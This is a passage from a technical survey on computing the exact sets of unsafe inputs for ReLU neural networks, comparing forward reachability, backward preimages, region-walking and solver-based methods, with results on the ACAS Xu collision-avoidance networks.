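| second only | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 | (0.5, −0.5), (1, −1), (0, −1) | 0.25 |
| neither | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 ≥ 1, never true | none | 0 |

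The trapezoid and the two triangles share only edges, so their union has area 1.25. The square has area 4, so 31.25% of the inputs are unsafe. The union is connected but not convex, because the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) both give an output of 1, which is unsafe, while their midpoint (0, 0) gives 0, which is safe.

Stars and triples hold the same information. If the input domain is a star with centre c and basis V, then after any number of steps the star has centre Mc + d and basis MV, where M and d come from the corresponding triple. The star's inequalities describe Q in terms of the coefficients. The two programs differ in how they store the polytope and test it against a hyperplane.

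Tran and colleagues store inequalities and solve linear programs, while Yang and colleagues store a face lattice. The lattice lists every face of a polytope, from its vertices and edges up to the polytope itself, and records which faces contain which. To test a neuron, Yang and colleagues' program evaluates mᵢ·x + dᵢ at every vertex of Q. If the values include both signs, the hyperplane mᵢ·x + dᵢ = 0 cuts Q.

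In the example, the first neuron's function x₁ + x₂ equals 2, 0, 0 and −2 at the four vertices of the square, so the cut runs along a diagonal and creates no new vertices. On the triangle where the first neuron is on, x₁ − x₂ equals 0 at (1, 1), 2 at (1, −1) and −2 at (−1, 1). The cut crosses the edge between (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and creates a new vertex at (0, 0).

In higher dimensions the program must also determine how the new faces fit together. Yang and colleagues show that this follows from the old lattice. If the hyperplane meets an edge, it also meets every larger face that contains the edge. Each face it cuts produces a new face one dimension lower, and the new faces contain one another in the same way as the faces they came from. In the paper's illustration, a plane separates one corner of a tetrahedron from the other three by cutting three edges, and the three new vertices form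 a triangle that is a face of both parts. The program thus gets the complete structure of both parts without converting between inequalities and vertices.

The drawback is the size of the lattice, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge becomes complicated in high dimensions. A box in n dimensions has 3ⁿ faces, counting the box itself, which gives 243 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and about 3.5 billion for twenty inputs.

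The same paper compares the two programs on seven small benchmark networks with two or three inputs. The star program ran out of time on three of them. On the other four, both programs found the same number of output sets (16,760, 4,339, 25,312 and 25,312), and the face-lattice program was between 2 and 25 times faster. An error in one program's splitting would probably have changed its count, though equal counts do not prove that the sets are the same.

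### Why nothing is missed or added

The correctness proof shows that, at every stage of the computation, the polytopes in the list together cover the input domain D. It also shows that, for every input x in a polytope Q, the values the network has computed so far are Mx + d, where M and d are those belonging to Q.

Both hold at the start, when the only polytope is D and the values are the inputs themselves. An affine layer does not change the polytopes. It changes the values from Mx + d to W(Mx + d) + b = (WM)x + (Wd + b), so the new matrix is WM and the new vector is Wd + b.

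The effect of the ReLU step at neuron i depends on the sign of mᵢ·x + dᵢ on Q. If this value is never negative, ReLU leaves it unchanged. If it is never positive, ReLU returns 0 throughout Q, and replacing row i of M and entry i of d with zeros gives the same result. If it takes both signs, the program divides Q into the part where it is at least 0 and the part where it is at most 0. Every input in Q lies in at least one part, so the polytopes still cover D, and the formula is correct on each part by the previous two cases. Inputs on the dividing hyperplane lie in both parts, but the two formulas agree there because the coordinate is 0.

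The computed unsafe pieces together contain exactly the unsafe inputs in D. The network has finitely many layers and neurons, so the computation reaches the output, where f(x) = Mx + d for every x in Q. If x lies in one of the computed unsafe pieces, then x is in D and Mx + d satisfies the inequalities of the unsafe region, so f(x) is unsafe. Conversely, if x is in D and f(x) is unsafe, then some Q contains x. Since f(x) = Mx + d on that Q, x satisfies the pulled-back inequalities and lies in the unsafe piece of Q. For a non-convex unsafe region, the same argument applies to each of its convex parts.

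The proof needs the inequalities of Q as well as the pulled-back condition. Suppose a second property for the example network forbids outputs of 0.5 or less. In the region where both neurons are on, the output is forbidden when x₁ ≤ 0.25. The input (0, 1) also satisfies this inequality, but it lies in a different region and its output is 1, which is allowed.

The argument also assumes exact arithmetic. A program that rounds its numbers can put an input very close to a boundary on the wrong side, or drop a very thin polytope. One way to look for such errors is to test the proof's two statements on random inputs, by finding a Q that contains each input and comparing Mx + d with the network's actual output. If no Q contains the input, the polytopes leave a gap. If the outputs clearly differ, the matrix or vector is wrong, or the program assigned the input to the wrong region.

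Direct evaluation can also expose a mistake in a single reported counterexample. When Yang and colleagues ran Reluplex on property 2, it returned a counterexample that did not violate the property. The property is violated only when the clear-of-conflict score is the highest of the five, and for this input it was the lowest.

### Other activation functions

Antal and colleagues extend the star algorithm from ReLU to any activation function made up of finitely many linear pieces. The program splits a star into one part for each piece of the function that the star's range touches. On each part, it multiplies the neuron's coordinate by the slope of the piece and adds the piece's constant. For example, the hard tanh function is constant below a lower limit, equal to its input between the limits, and constant again above the upper limit, so a neuron can split a star into three parts. As with ReLU,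 these steps add no coefficients, and the final inequalities still describe inputs.

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. If the factor is positive, the function has an inverse, so the activation step no longer merges different inputs. But the output layer can merge them when it has fewer outputs than the network has inputs, as in the worked example, so the program still needs the record.

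The unit step function affects the correctness proof because its two constant pieces give different values on the dividing hyperplane. If the function returns 0 below zero and 1 from zero upwards, a program that includes the boundary in both parts will record two outputs for the input 0. If the property forbids an output of 0, the input 0 will then wrongly appear in the unsafe set. To avoid this, the program has to keep one of the two inequalities strict.

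Antal and colleagues also allow input domains that are unbounded in some direction. The exact algorithm stays the same, though the unsafe pieces may then be unbounded polyhedra. Only the approximate version needs new formulas, because its triangle around the graph of ReLU depends on the lower and upper bounds l and u.

### Reusing the result for another property

The unsafe region enters the procedure only in step 5. Everything before that depends on the network and the input domain, so a second property with the same domain can use the same list of triples or stars. In the example, the second property, which forbids outputs of 0.5 or less, needs only four new intersections:

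| Neurons on | Pulled-back condition | Unsafe area |
|---|---|---|
| both | x₁ ≤ 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| first only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| second only | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| neither | 0 ≤ 0.5, always true | 1 |

The unsafe area totals 1.9375, or about 48% of the square. The region where neither neuron is on had no unsafe inputs under the first property, but all of it is unsafe under this one.

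In the ACAS Xu experiments of Tran and colleagues, computing the reachable set took about 95% of the verification time on average. Properties with the same input domain can share this set, whereas Reluplex would have to start again for every property. Yang and colleagues needed 31,312 seconds in total to check property 1 on all 45 networks, but then only 255 seconds for property 2, which has the same domain.

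The same list also works for a smaller domain. If D′ is a polytope inside D, each triple remains valid on Q ∩ D′, and the program only has to remove the triples for which this intersection is empty. If the example's domain shrinks to the left half of the square, where x₁ ≤ 0, the largest output falls from 2 to 1, and only (0, 1) and (0, −1) still violate the first property. The stored output intervals alone could not have shown this, because they do not record which outputs come from the left half. Yang and colleagues suggest dividing a wide input range into smaller ones and building a library of their reachable sets, so that a later analysis within the range only requires looking them up.

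A larger domain requires new computation for the inputs outside the old one. Changing the weights of a hidden layer generally invalidates the triples from that layer on. But if only the output layer changes, the polytopes Q and the matrices and vectors at the last hidden layer remain correct, and the program only needs to apply the new output weights before the intersection.

Reuse also requires the program to keep the triples of regions that are safe under the first property, since any of them may be unsafe under the next one. Discarding safe branches early reduces the work for one property but leaves an incomplete list of triples for checking another.

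## Finding the unsafe pieces without computing the whole reachable set

Most of the sets that the forward computation carries to the output contain no unsafe inputs. In the demonstration by Tran and colleagues on N₂,₈, 361 of the 421 final stars missed the unsafe region. In their 2021 paper on repair, Yang and colleagues therefore add a quick test that discards a set once the test shows that it can lead only to safe outputs.

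### Discarding safe branches early

Their algorithm is a recursive procedure. It takes a set S that has reached some layer, along with a record of the inputs that S came from, and goes through four steps:

1. If S has reached the output layer, pull the unsafe region back to the input and return the unsafe piece, if there is one.
2. Otherwise, compute an outer bound on all the outputs that S can lead to through the remaining layers.
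3. If the bound does not meet the unsafe region, discard S.
4. If it does, split S exactly at the neurons of the next layer and apply the procedure to each resulting set, finishing one before starting the next.

The bound in step 2 comes from a relaxation that never splits. If the value z entering a neuron runs from l < 0 to u > 0, the neuron's output h satisfies

uz/(u − l) ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

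These two lines are parallel, so with the limits on z they enclose a parallelogram around the graph of ReLU. It is larger than the triangle that Tran and colleagues use, but it suits a program that stores vertices. Each vertex of S becomes two, one on each line, and the vertical gap between them is always the same. The program can therefore store the midpoints and a single vector for half the gap. After it has relaxed n neurons, m stored points and n vectors represent m · 2ⁿ points. To find the minimum of an affine function a·y + b over the bound, the program computes a·v + b at each stored point v, subtracts |a·w| for every stored vector w, and takes the lowest result. This requires no linear programming.

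For step 3, suppose the unsafe region consists of the outputs that satisfy all of several inequalities of the form a·y + b ≤ 0. If the minimum of a·y + b over the bound is positive for at least one of them, no output in the bound is unsafe. For the condition "COC is the lowest", this happens when one particular advisory scores below COC throughout the bound. Yang and colleagues also give a version of the test that treats S as safe unless some vertex of the bound satisfies all the inequalities. That version can miss unsafe inputs. If the bound is the interval from −2 to 2 and the unsafe region runs from −0.5 to 0.5, neither endpoint of the bound is unsafe, but the two intervals overlap.

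A network with one input and two hidden layers shows the procedure at work. Let x run from −1 to 1, with

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x),
k₁ = ReLU(h₁ − 0.5), k₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5),
y = 4k₁ − k₂,

and let outputs of 1 or more be unsafe. The input 1 gives an output of 2, so no valid bound can clear the whole domain, and the first layer splits it at x = 0. On the left half, k₁ is 0 and the value entering the last neuron runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The relaxation puts k₂ between −0.25 and 0.5, and y between −0.5 and 0.25. This is below 1, so the program discards the left half without splitting it again at x = −0.5. On the right half, the bound on y runs from −1 to 2. The program splits this half at x = 0.5, and the inequality 4(x − 0.5) ≥ 1 gives the unsafe input set, the interval from 0.75 to 1.

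Discarding a set cannot lose an unsafe input. The program discards a set only when its outer bound does not meet the unsafe region, and the bound contains every output of that set, so none of the set's inputs can be unsafe. The program processes the remaining sets exactly, so their unsafe pieces are also exact. However, the output set is no longer complete. In the example, the remaining branches produce outputs from 0 to 2, while the network's reachable set runs from −0.5 to 2.

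### Why the search cannot stop early

The depth-first order in step 4 resembles the search order of Bak and colleagues. Their program stops at the first violation, but one that has to return every unsafe input must keep going, so depth-first order saves memory without reducing the number of sets to process. If every set splits into at most s sets at each of k layers, going layer by layer can require storing sᵏ sets at once. Finishing one branch at a time requires storing at most about ks unprocessed sets, plus the unsafe pieces already found.

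However tight the bound, pruning cannot discard a set that contains an unsafe input, so the program must still process every set that leads to an unsafe piece. Pruning therefore saves the most computation when the unsafe inputs lie in few linear regions. For a network with large unsafe areas, the program could also test whether the outer bound lies entirely inside the unsafe region. If it does, every input in the set is unsafe, and the program could record the whole polytope without splitting it further. The published algorithm does not include this test.

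Yang and colleagues report that their method is about five times faster than their earlier exact method, which has neither the pruning nor the depth-first search, and that it halves memory use. They compared the two on a simulated rocket lander whose controller network has nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Across 15 repair runs, the new method was 4.7 times faster on average and used 64.5% less memory, typically around 15 GB instead of more than 40 GB. They report speed-ups of 3.6 to 6.8 times in the text, but the lowest ratio in their table is about 3.3.

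The same comparison on 11 collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each shows no clear gain. The new method was faster on six, slower on four and level on one. Yang and colleagues say the reachability computation was too short for a difference to show. That fits most of the networks, which took under ten seconds, but on the slowest one the new method took 61.6 seconds and the old one 56.8. In the worst case, the number of sets still grows as 2ⁿ with n neurons, and each failed bound adds work. The group later released Veritex, a tool for both exact and outer-bound analysis, which Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues describe in *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*.

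### Working backwards from the unsafe outputs

Another way to avoid safe branches is to start from the unsafe region and compute its preimage one layer at a time, from output to input. *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) does this with two rules. The first handles an affine layer v ↦ Wv + a by substituting y = Wv + a into Ay ≤ b, which gives AWv ≤ b − Aa.

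The preimage of a set {y : Ay ≤ b} under a ReLU layer is a union over all on/off patterns of the layer. If D is the diagonal matrix of one pattern, that pattern contributes the values z with ADz ≤ b, zᵢ ≥ 0 for every neuron that is on, and zᵢ ≤ 0 for every neuron that is off. The preimage of a union is the union of the preimages, so the program can treat each set separately at the preceding layer. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) describes the computability of such preimages as an old result.

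In the two-input example of the previous section, y = h₁ + h₂ and outputs of 1 or more are unsafe. Going back through the ReLU step gives three non-empty sets of values z₁ and z₂:

- z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1, with both values at least 0
- z₁ ≥ 1 and z₂ ≤ 0
- z₂ ≥ 1 and z₁ ≤ 0.

The pattern with both neurons off would require 0 ≥ 1. Substituting z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and restricting the result to the input square gives the same trapezoid and two triangles as the forward method.

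The backward method never follows a branch that ends in safe outputs, but it can follow branches that no input reaches. For example, if outputs of 0.5 or more are unsafe in the |x| network, the pattern with both neurons on gives the nonempty set of pairs with z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0.5 and both values at least 0. The next step back requires z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, which always add up to 0, so no input reaches this set. In a deep network, such a set may pass back through several more layers and split at each one before it becomes empty. A program can reduce this wasted work by first computing outer bounds forward from the input domain and dropping any backward set outside them.

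Without such checks, a layer of 50 neurons, as in the ACAS Xu networks, can turn each incoming set into as many as 2⁵⁰ sets, about 10¹⁵. Matoba and Fleuret conjecture that computing a preimage takes roughly as much computation as one exact verification, since both require considering every on/off pattern in the worst case. They give no proof or timings.

They demonstrate the method by computing an exact map of the five turning advisories for a fixed angle between two aircraft, using a 16-neuron network they trained themselves. The usual way to draw such a map is to evaluate the network on a grid, which leaves the advisory uncertain in every cell that a decision boundary crosses. With 40 cells per input dimension, they found that 5.1% of the cells had corners with different advisories. With 200 per dimension, or 125 times as many cells, the share was still 1.0%. An analysis that follows an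 encounter over many time steps has to allow for every advisory possible in such a cell, so the grid introduces an error that can grow with each step, and exact preimages avoid it.

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) compares exact and approximate preimages on nine small networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with a single hidden layer of 21 neurons and three inputs left free. The exact preimages had 131 polytopes on average, though 21 neurons have about 2.1 million possible on/off patterns. The inner approximations averaged 12 polytopes, took less than 20 seconds for every network, and were on average 564 times faster to compute than the exact preimages. For a parking task with two inputs, Zhang and colleagues chose a single hidden layer of 20 neurons so they could still compute the exact preimage for comparison.

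### Walking from one linear region to the next

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2020) starts from one input, finds its linear region, and then moves to neighbouring regions until it has visited all of them. It doesn't compute sets layer by layer, either forwards or backwards.

For each linear region, the program derives one inequality per neuron from the activation pattern. Most of these inequalities are redundant, meaning that the others imply them. To test one, the program solves a linear program that maximises its left-hand side subject to the others. If the maximum does not exceed the right-hand side, the inequality is redundant. An ACAS Xu region can need up to 300 of these linear programs, but a quick check with a bounding box finds about 90% of the redundant inequalities. The remaining inequalities correspond to the region's facets, which are its flat sides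 of one dimension less. Each facet borders a neighbouring region, and the program adds that region's activation pattern to a list unless it is already there. In each region it visits, the program finds the unsafe inputs by computing which inputs the network maps into the unsafe set of outputs.

A program can save finished regions to disk and keep only their activation patterns in memory. The forward method has to keep its unfinished polytopes and matrices available because later neurons may split them.

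The difficult step is finding the neighbour's activation pattern. Neighbouring patterns can differ in more than one neuron, although *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) says they differ in exactly one. In the |x| network, one neuron turns off and the other turns on at x = 0. Switching only one of them gives a pattern that holds only at x = 0, so the walk does not reach the other side. A neuron in a later layer can also change state at a facet that belongs to an earlier neuron. In ReLU(ReLU(x)), the second neuron receives the constant 0 while x is negative, then turns on together with the first when x becomes positive.

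Vincent and Schwager therefore check every neuron whose input is zero on the shared facet. They go through the layers in order and recompute each such neuron's affine function with the new states of the earlier neurons. If the function is now zero everywhere, they set the neuron to off. Otherwise, they switch its state. As printed, this rule fails when a neuron's input is zero at the facet but has the same sign on both sides. For example, a second-layer neuron that receives |x| is on for both positive and negative x, but the rule turns it off. This failure requires an exact coincidence in the weights, like the zero biases here. Evaluating the network at a point just beyond the facet would give the correct pattern.

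The paper tests the method on property 3 of four ACAS Xu networks, using one processor core. The times in seconds were:

| Network | Result | Region-to-region | Face lattice | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₇ | unsafe | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 |
| N₁,₈ | unsafe | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 |
| N₃,₈ | safe | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 |
| N₅,₆ | safe | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 |

The 0.01-second results measure only the time to find the first unsafe region, because the program stopped there instead of finding all unsafe inputs. The two safe networks give a better indication of the time a full search takes, because the program had to visit every region in the domain. On both, it took about twice as long as the face-lattice method. The depth-first method of Bak and colleagues can also stop early, although Vincent and Schwager present early stopping as an advantage over all exact methods that go layer by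 layer.

They also applied the walk to a network that predicts the motion of a damped pendulum one tenth of a second ahead. Chaining 50 copies of this 12-neuron network gives a 600-neuron network that predicts five seconds ahead. Its input domain has 2,781 linear regions, and computing the forward reachable set took 87 seconds on a 2013 laptop. They then computed all the starting states from which the network predicts that the pendulum will be close to rest after five seconds. All of these states had positive angles, although the physical pendulum behaves the same way on both sides. Sampling a handful of starting states might not have revealed this fault.

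The walk reaches every region because the regions of a convex domain connect through shared facets. Entering only the regions that contain unsafe inputs would save time, but it can miss some unsafe inputs because these regions need not connect. For ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(−x − 0.5) on the domain from −1 to 1, with outputs of 0.25 or more unsafe, the unsafe inputs lie at both ends. The region between −0.5 and 0.5 is entirely safe, so a restricted walk that starts at one end never reaches the other.

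*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a restricted walk to check barrier certificates, which are functions of a system's state meant to prove that the system never enters an unsafe state. One condition is that no trajectory can leave the set where the function is at least 0. This can be checked on the boundary, where the function equals 0, so the program visits only the linear regions that the boundary passes through. It finds the first one by repeatedly halving a line segment between a point with a positive value and a point with a negative one. Ren and colleagues prove that the walk then finds all the others if the boundary is connected. One connected part is enough for a certificate, but the boundary of an unsafe input set may have many parts, and the walk would need a starting point on each.

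The restricted walk still slows down quickly as the certificate grows. For a system with six state variables, increasing the certificate's two hidden layers from 8 to 12 neurons each made the whole verification about 90 times slower. The method of Woods and colleagues also visits only part of the input space. To explain why a network produced one decision rather than another, it walks outwards from an input until it finds a region with the other decision. Woods and colleagues consider a method by Balestriero and LeCun the best known for listing every region. Its running time is proportional to the number of regions, but it has to solve many linear programs.

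### Excluding one activation pattern at a time

A solver that returns a single counterexample can also produce the complete set if a program calls it repeatedly. The solver needs a variable for the state of each neuron. Mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers, provides this with a variable δ that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. For a neuron with input z between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints

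h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

force h to equal ReLU(z). With δ = 1 they reduce to h = z ≥ 0, and with δ = 0 they give h = 0 and z ≤ 0.

Suppose that the solver finds an unsafe input with pattern δ*. Excluding just this input would achieve little, since infinitely many others may surround it. Instead, the program uses the pattern to compute the whole unsafe piece, as in the pull-back step of the previous section, and then adds the constraint

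Σ(1 − δᵢ) over neurons with δᵢ* = 1, plus Σδᵢ over neurons with δᵢ* = 0, ≥ 1.

This constraint requires at least one neuron to have a different state, so it rules out only that pattern. The solver runs again, and when it proves that no solution remains, the list of pieces is complete.

In the two-input example, the first call might return (1, 0), where both neurons are on. The program records the trapezoid and excludes that pattern. The next two calls can return (0, 1) and (0, −1), which lead to the two triangles, and a fourth call proves that nothing else is unsafe. In general, K patterns with unsafe inputs require K + 1 calls. An input on a boundary is compatible with several patterns, so some calls may add only a thin piece already contained in a neighbour.

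This approach never has to list the safe regions, which makes it attractive when there are few unsafe pieces. But each call is a hard search, and finding the 60 unsafe stars that Tran and colleagues found on N₂,₈ would take at least 61 calls, the last of which must prove that the rest of the domain is safe. Vincent and Schwager's results suggest that such a proof can take much longer than finding a violation. Reluplex found a counterexample on each of the two unsafe networks in under five seconds, but needed about four and six minutes to prove the other two safe.

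### Hybrid zonotopes

The on/off variables can also become part of the description of a set. A zonotope is the set of points c + Gξ, where c is a centre, G is a matrix and every entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope adds variables that take only two values, along with linear equations that link all the variables. It consists of the points

c + Gξ + Hβ, with −1 ≤ ξᵢ ≤ 1, βⱼ = −1 or 1, and Aξ + Bβ = d.

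Fixing every βⱼ leaves a single polytope, which may be empty, so one such formula with m two-valued variables can describe a union of up to 2ᵐ polytopes.

One way to put a ReLU neuron into this form is to write its input as z = p − q and its output as h = p, with

0 ≤ p ≤ uδ and 0 ≤ q ≤ −l(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, then q = 0 and the output equals the input. If δ = 0, then p = 0 and the output is 0. An extra non-negative variable turns each upper limit into an equation, and rescaling brings all the variables into the required ranges. Each neuron adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations. For an ACAS Xu network with five free inputs, this gives 300 binary variables, 1,205 continuous variables and 900 equations. The condition "COC is the lowest" adds another four continuous variables and four equations. Keeping only the input coordinates then gives an exact description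 of the unsafe input set, and the size of this description grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

However, this description doesn't show whether the set is empty. To find out, a solver has to search for values of the binary variables that leave the equations with a solution, as in the previous method. Listing the pieces requires finding every such combination of values, either by excluding each one once it is found and searching again, or by fixing the variables one at a time, which again splits the domain neuron by neuron. Computing volumes generally requires this list too.

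Hybrid zonotopes are useful because a program can combine sets before listing their pieces. For example, if a network steers an aircraft whose motion follows a linear model, the program can apply the model, intersect the result with another constraint and repeat this for several time steps. Each step adds variables and equations, but the program has to enumerate polytopes only if someone needs the individual pieces at the end.

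## Failure regions found in ACAS Xu and how to describe them

Two papers from a group at Vanderbilt University report how many pieces make up a complete unsafe input set of an ACAS Xu network. Tran and colleagues found 60 stars for N₂,₈, and Yang and colleagues (2020) found 104 polytopes for N₁,₂.

| | N₂,₈ | N₁,₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs | COC score at least 15.8 and strong right score at most 15.09 | COC score is the highest of the five (property 2) |
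| Sets in the exact reachable set | 421 | 45,606 |
| Pieces of the unsafe input set | 60 (14% of the sets) | 104 (0.2%) |
| Time for the reachable set | about 31 s | 92 s |
| Time for the unsafe outputs afterwards | 0.99 s to build the unsafe input set | 0.64 s to check the property |
| Computer | 90 cores of a 96-core cloud machine, 384 GB of memory | 8 processors of a desktop machine, 64 GB of memory |

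The 0.99 seconds cover only the last step, which starts from the finished reachable set. The 31 seconds are the time Tran and colleagues report for verifying the unmodified property on the same network. Computing the reachable set normally takes nearly all of that time. On a single core, the same verification took 790 seconds, while Reluplex took 653.

Neither set shows a violation of the benchmark as its designers wrote it. N₂,₈ satisfies the original property, so Tran and colleagues chose new thresholds that it would violate. In every output that the new property forbids, strong right scores at least 0.71 lower than COC (the lowest score wins), which is acceptable with an intruder straight ahead. The 60 stars show that the method works, but they do not describe a fault in the network. N₁,₂ does break the condition of property 2, but the designers wrote that property only for the 36 networks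 whose previous advisory is not COC, and the previous advisory for N₁,₂ is COC.

The figure of 421 stars is also hard to match with later counts. For N₂,₈, Yang and colleagues report 326 sets on property 3 and 1,805 on property 4, and their own program and the star program agree on both counts. Neither paper explains the difference from 421, which may arise because the input bounds varied under the same property label. For example, Yang and colleagues label one picture as property 4 but list bounds that combine the speeds of property 4 with the intruder heading of property 3. Piece counts from two studies are comparable only if the input bounds are identical.

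### Results on all 45 networks

Yang and colleagues tested the first four properties on every network, including those the designers had left out. They allowed five hours per case.

| Property | Sets per network | Total time | Networks in violation | Violations among the networks the property was written for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,810 to 1,295,596 | 31,312 s | 0 | 0 of 45 |
| 2 | the same sets | 255 s | 39 | 34 of 36 |
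| 3 | 88 to 70,631 | 511 s | 3 | 0 of 42 |
| 4 | 157 to 19,143 | 296 s | 3 | 0 of 42 |

The 255 seconds for property 2 cover only the time spent checking the roughly 17 million sets that the program had already computed for property 1. From scratch, property 2 would take about as long as property 1. That longer time is the one to compare with ReluVal, a verifier that bounds the outputs with interval arithmetic and keeps splitting the input range until the bounds are tight enough. ReluVal took 28,019 seconds on property 2, which is slightly less than a run from scratch would take, although it is about 110 times the 255 seconds.

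On property 1, ReluVal needed only 467 seconds for all 45 networks. The exact method took 67 times as long because it had to compute every set, even though every network was safe. However, ReluVal's running time is much less predictable. On property 2, it spent about 27,500 of its 28,019 seconds on three networks, N₃,₃, N₄,₂ and N₅,₃. These were ordinary cases for the exact method, which took between 230 and 940 seconds on each, including the time to compute the reachable sets.

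The number of linear regions depends on the input domain as much as on the network. N₁,₁ has the fewest sets of all 45 networks on the domain of property 1, but the most on the domains of properties 3 and 4. The star program finished property 1 within the time limit on only 14 of the 45 networks. On those 14, it found the same number of sets as the face-lattice program.

### Which networks violate property 2

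Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, set out to repair every network that violates property 2, and they count 34 such networks instead of 39. Their list starts at N₂,₁, so it leaves out the nine networks whose previous advisory is COC. Yang and colleagues found five of those nine, N₁,₂ to N₁,₆, to be unsafe, which accounts for the difference. Both studies find N₃,₃ and N₄,₂ safe.

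The original Reluplex test covered the same 36 networks and reported 35 violations, one more than the later studies. If the later results are right, the extra violation must be on N₃,₃ or N₄,₂. Reluplex timed out on both when Yang and colleagues ran it again, while ReluVal and the exact method found both safe. Rounding may have caused the extra violation, since in the same rerun Reluplex returned a false counterexample on N₁,₇. The original results give only totals, so they do not settle the matter. (The detailed table of Yang and colleagues also lists N₁,₅ as safe according to ReluVal, against every other method. The time in that entry is identical to the time for N₁,₈, and their summary credits ReluVal with 39 violations, so this is probably a copying error.)

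The people who designed the original test later accepted the violations of property 2. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so a network whose previous advisory was a turn may score COC badly even when the intruder is far away. This explanation does not work for N₁,₂ to N₁,₆. Their previous advisory was COC, so the same bias should favour COC, but for some inputs they score it as the worst of the five advisories. The 104 polytopes on N₁,₂ are therefore harder to excuse than the violations of property 2, even though the property does not formally cover them.

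Properties 3 and 4 fail only on N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉, which the designers excluded from both properties. These networks apply when at least 60 seconds remain before the aircraft lose their vertical separation. An intruder less than 1,800 feet ahead will have passed long before then, so COC is probably the right advice. If each of the first four properties is checked only on the networks the designers intended it for, the only violations are the 34 of property 2.

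### Projections and slices

A list of 104 five-dimensional polytopes is exact, but it is too long to read, since each polytope may have more than 300 inequalities. Both papers therefore also plot their sets. A plot has only two or three axes, so it has to leave out some of the input variables, and there are two ways to do this.

A projection onto two inputs shows every pair of values that is unsafe for at least one setting of the other three inputs. A slice fixes those three inputs and shows the pairs that are unsafe at that setting.

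A projection can make an unsafe set look like it fills the whole input space, while a slice can miss the same set entirely. For example, let five inputs each run from 0 to 1, and let an input be unsafe when x₃, x₄ and x₅ are all at most 0.1. The unsafe set fills one-thousandth of the box, but its projection onto x₁ and x₂ covers the whole square. The slice through the middle of the box, where x₃, x₄ and x₅ are all 0.5, contains no unsafe inputs.

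If a projection onto two inputs is empty, there are no unsafe inputs. If only part of it is blank, the pairs in that part are safe whatever the other three inputs are. Each pair in a filled area is unsafe for at least one choice of the other inputs, but not necessarily for all. A slice fixes the other three inputs, so every filled point is a real counterexample, but pairs in a blank area are known to be safe only at those fixed values. Ten projections cover every pair of the five inputs, while taking slices at only ten values of each fixed input would require 10,000 plots.

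Both kinds of picture can also show the wrong number of separate areas. In the worked example with two inputs, where y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and outputs of 1 or more are unsafe, the unsafe set is a single connected area, but the slice at x₁ = 0.25 consists of two separate intervals of x₂, from −1 to −0.75 and from 0.75 to 1. Projections can merge separate areas. If the unsafe inputs in a three-dimensional box lie in one thin layer at the bottom and another at the top, the projection seen from above shows one area.

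A shaded projection avoids some of these problems. The program colours each pair by the share of its completions that are unsafe, instead of marking the pair unsafe when any completion is. In the worked example, the plain projection onto x₁ is the interval from 0 to 1. The shaded version shows that the unsafe share of x₂ values is zero for negative x₁, rises to 50% as x₁ goes from 0 to 0.5, and is 100% from there on. Shading takes more computation because the program must compute the volume of a slice for every point of the picture.

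Whether a slice or a projection is easier to compute depends on how the program stores its polytopes. If it stores inequalities, it only has to substitute the fixed values to get a slice. If it stores vertices, as in the face lattice, it can project a polytope by taking the convex hull of the projected vertices. In either case, the program handles each polytope separately and draws the results together.

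The range of each input over the whole unsafe set is a useful first summary. For a piece stored as inequalities, two linear programs per input find the smallest and largest values, so the set on N₁,₂ would need 1,040 small linear programs. The ranges form a box that contains every unsafe input but may also contain many safe ones. In the worked example, the box runs from 0 to 1 in x₁ and from −1 to 1 in x₂, and 62.5% of it is unsafe.

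### Pieces and separate areas

The number of pieces measures how finely the network divides the unsafe area, not how large that area is. Adding a hidden neuron whose output has a weight of zero changes neither the network's function nor its unsafe input set, but it splits every piece that crosses the boundary where the neuron switches on. The 104 pieces on N₁,₂ could form one connected area, 104 isolated ones or anything in between.

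A program can find the connected areas by comparing the pieces in pairs. Two polytopes meet if their combined inequalities have a solution, and checking this takes one linear feasibility problem. The program builds a graph with a node for each piece and an edge between any two pieces that meet. Each connected group of nodes is one connected area of the unsafe set, because each polytope is connected and pieces from different groups share no point. The 60 stars on N₂,₈ have 1,770 pairs and the 104 polytopes on N₁,₂ have 5,356, so the computation is small compared with finding the pieces. Comparing bounding boxes first rules out many pairs.

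Rounding makes this test less reliable. Neighbouring pieces usually share a facet, and a tiny error in one coefficient can open a gap between them, making the program report two areas instead of one. A small tolerance closes such gaps but can also join separate areas. Neither Tran and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report how many connected areas their sets have.

For a human reader, the best description may ignore the linear regions altogether. The computed set of the worked example has a trapezoid and two triangles, with edges along the lines where the neurons switch. But an input in the square is unsafe exactly when at least one of three conditions holds:

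- x₁ ≥ 0.5
- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1
- x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1.

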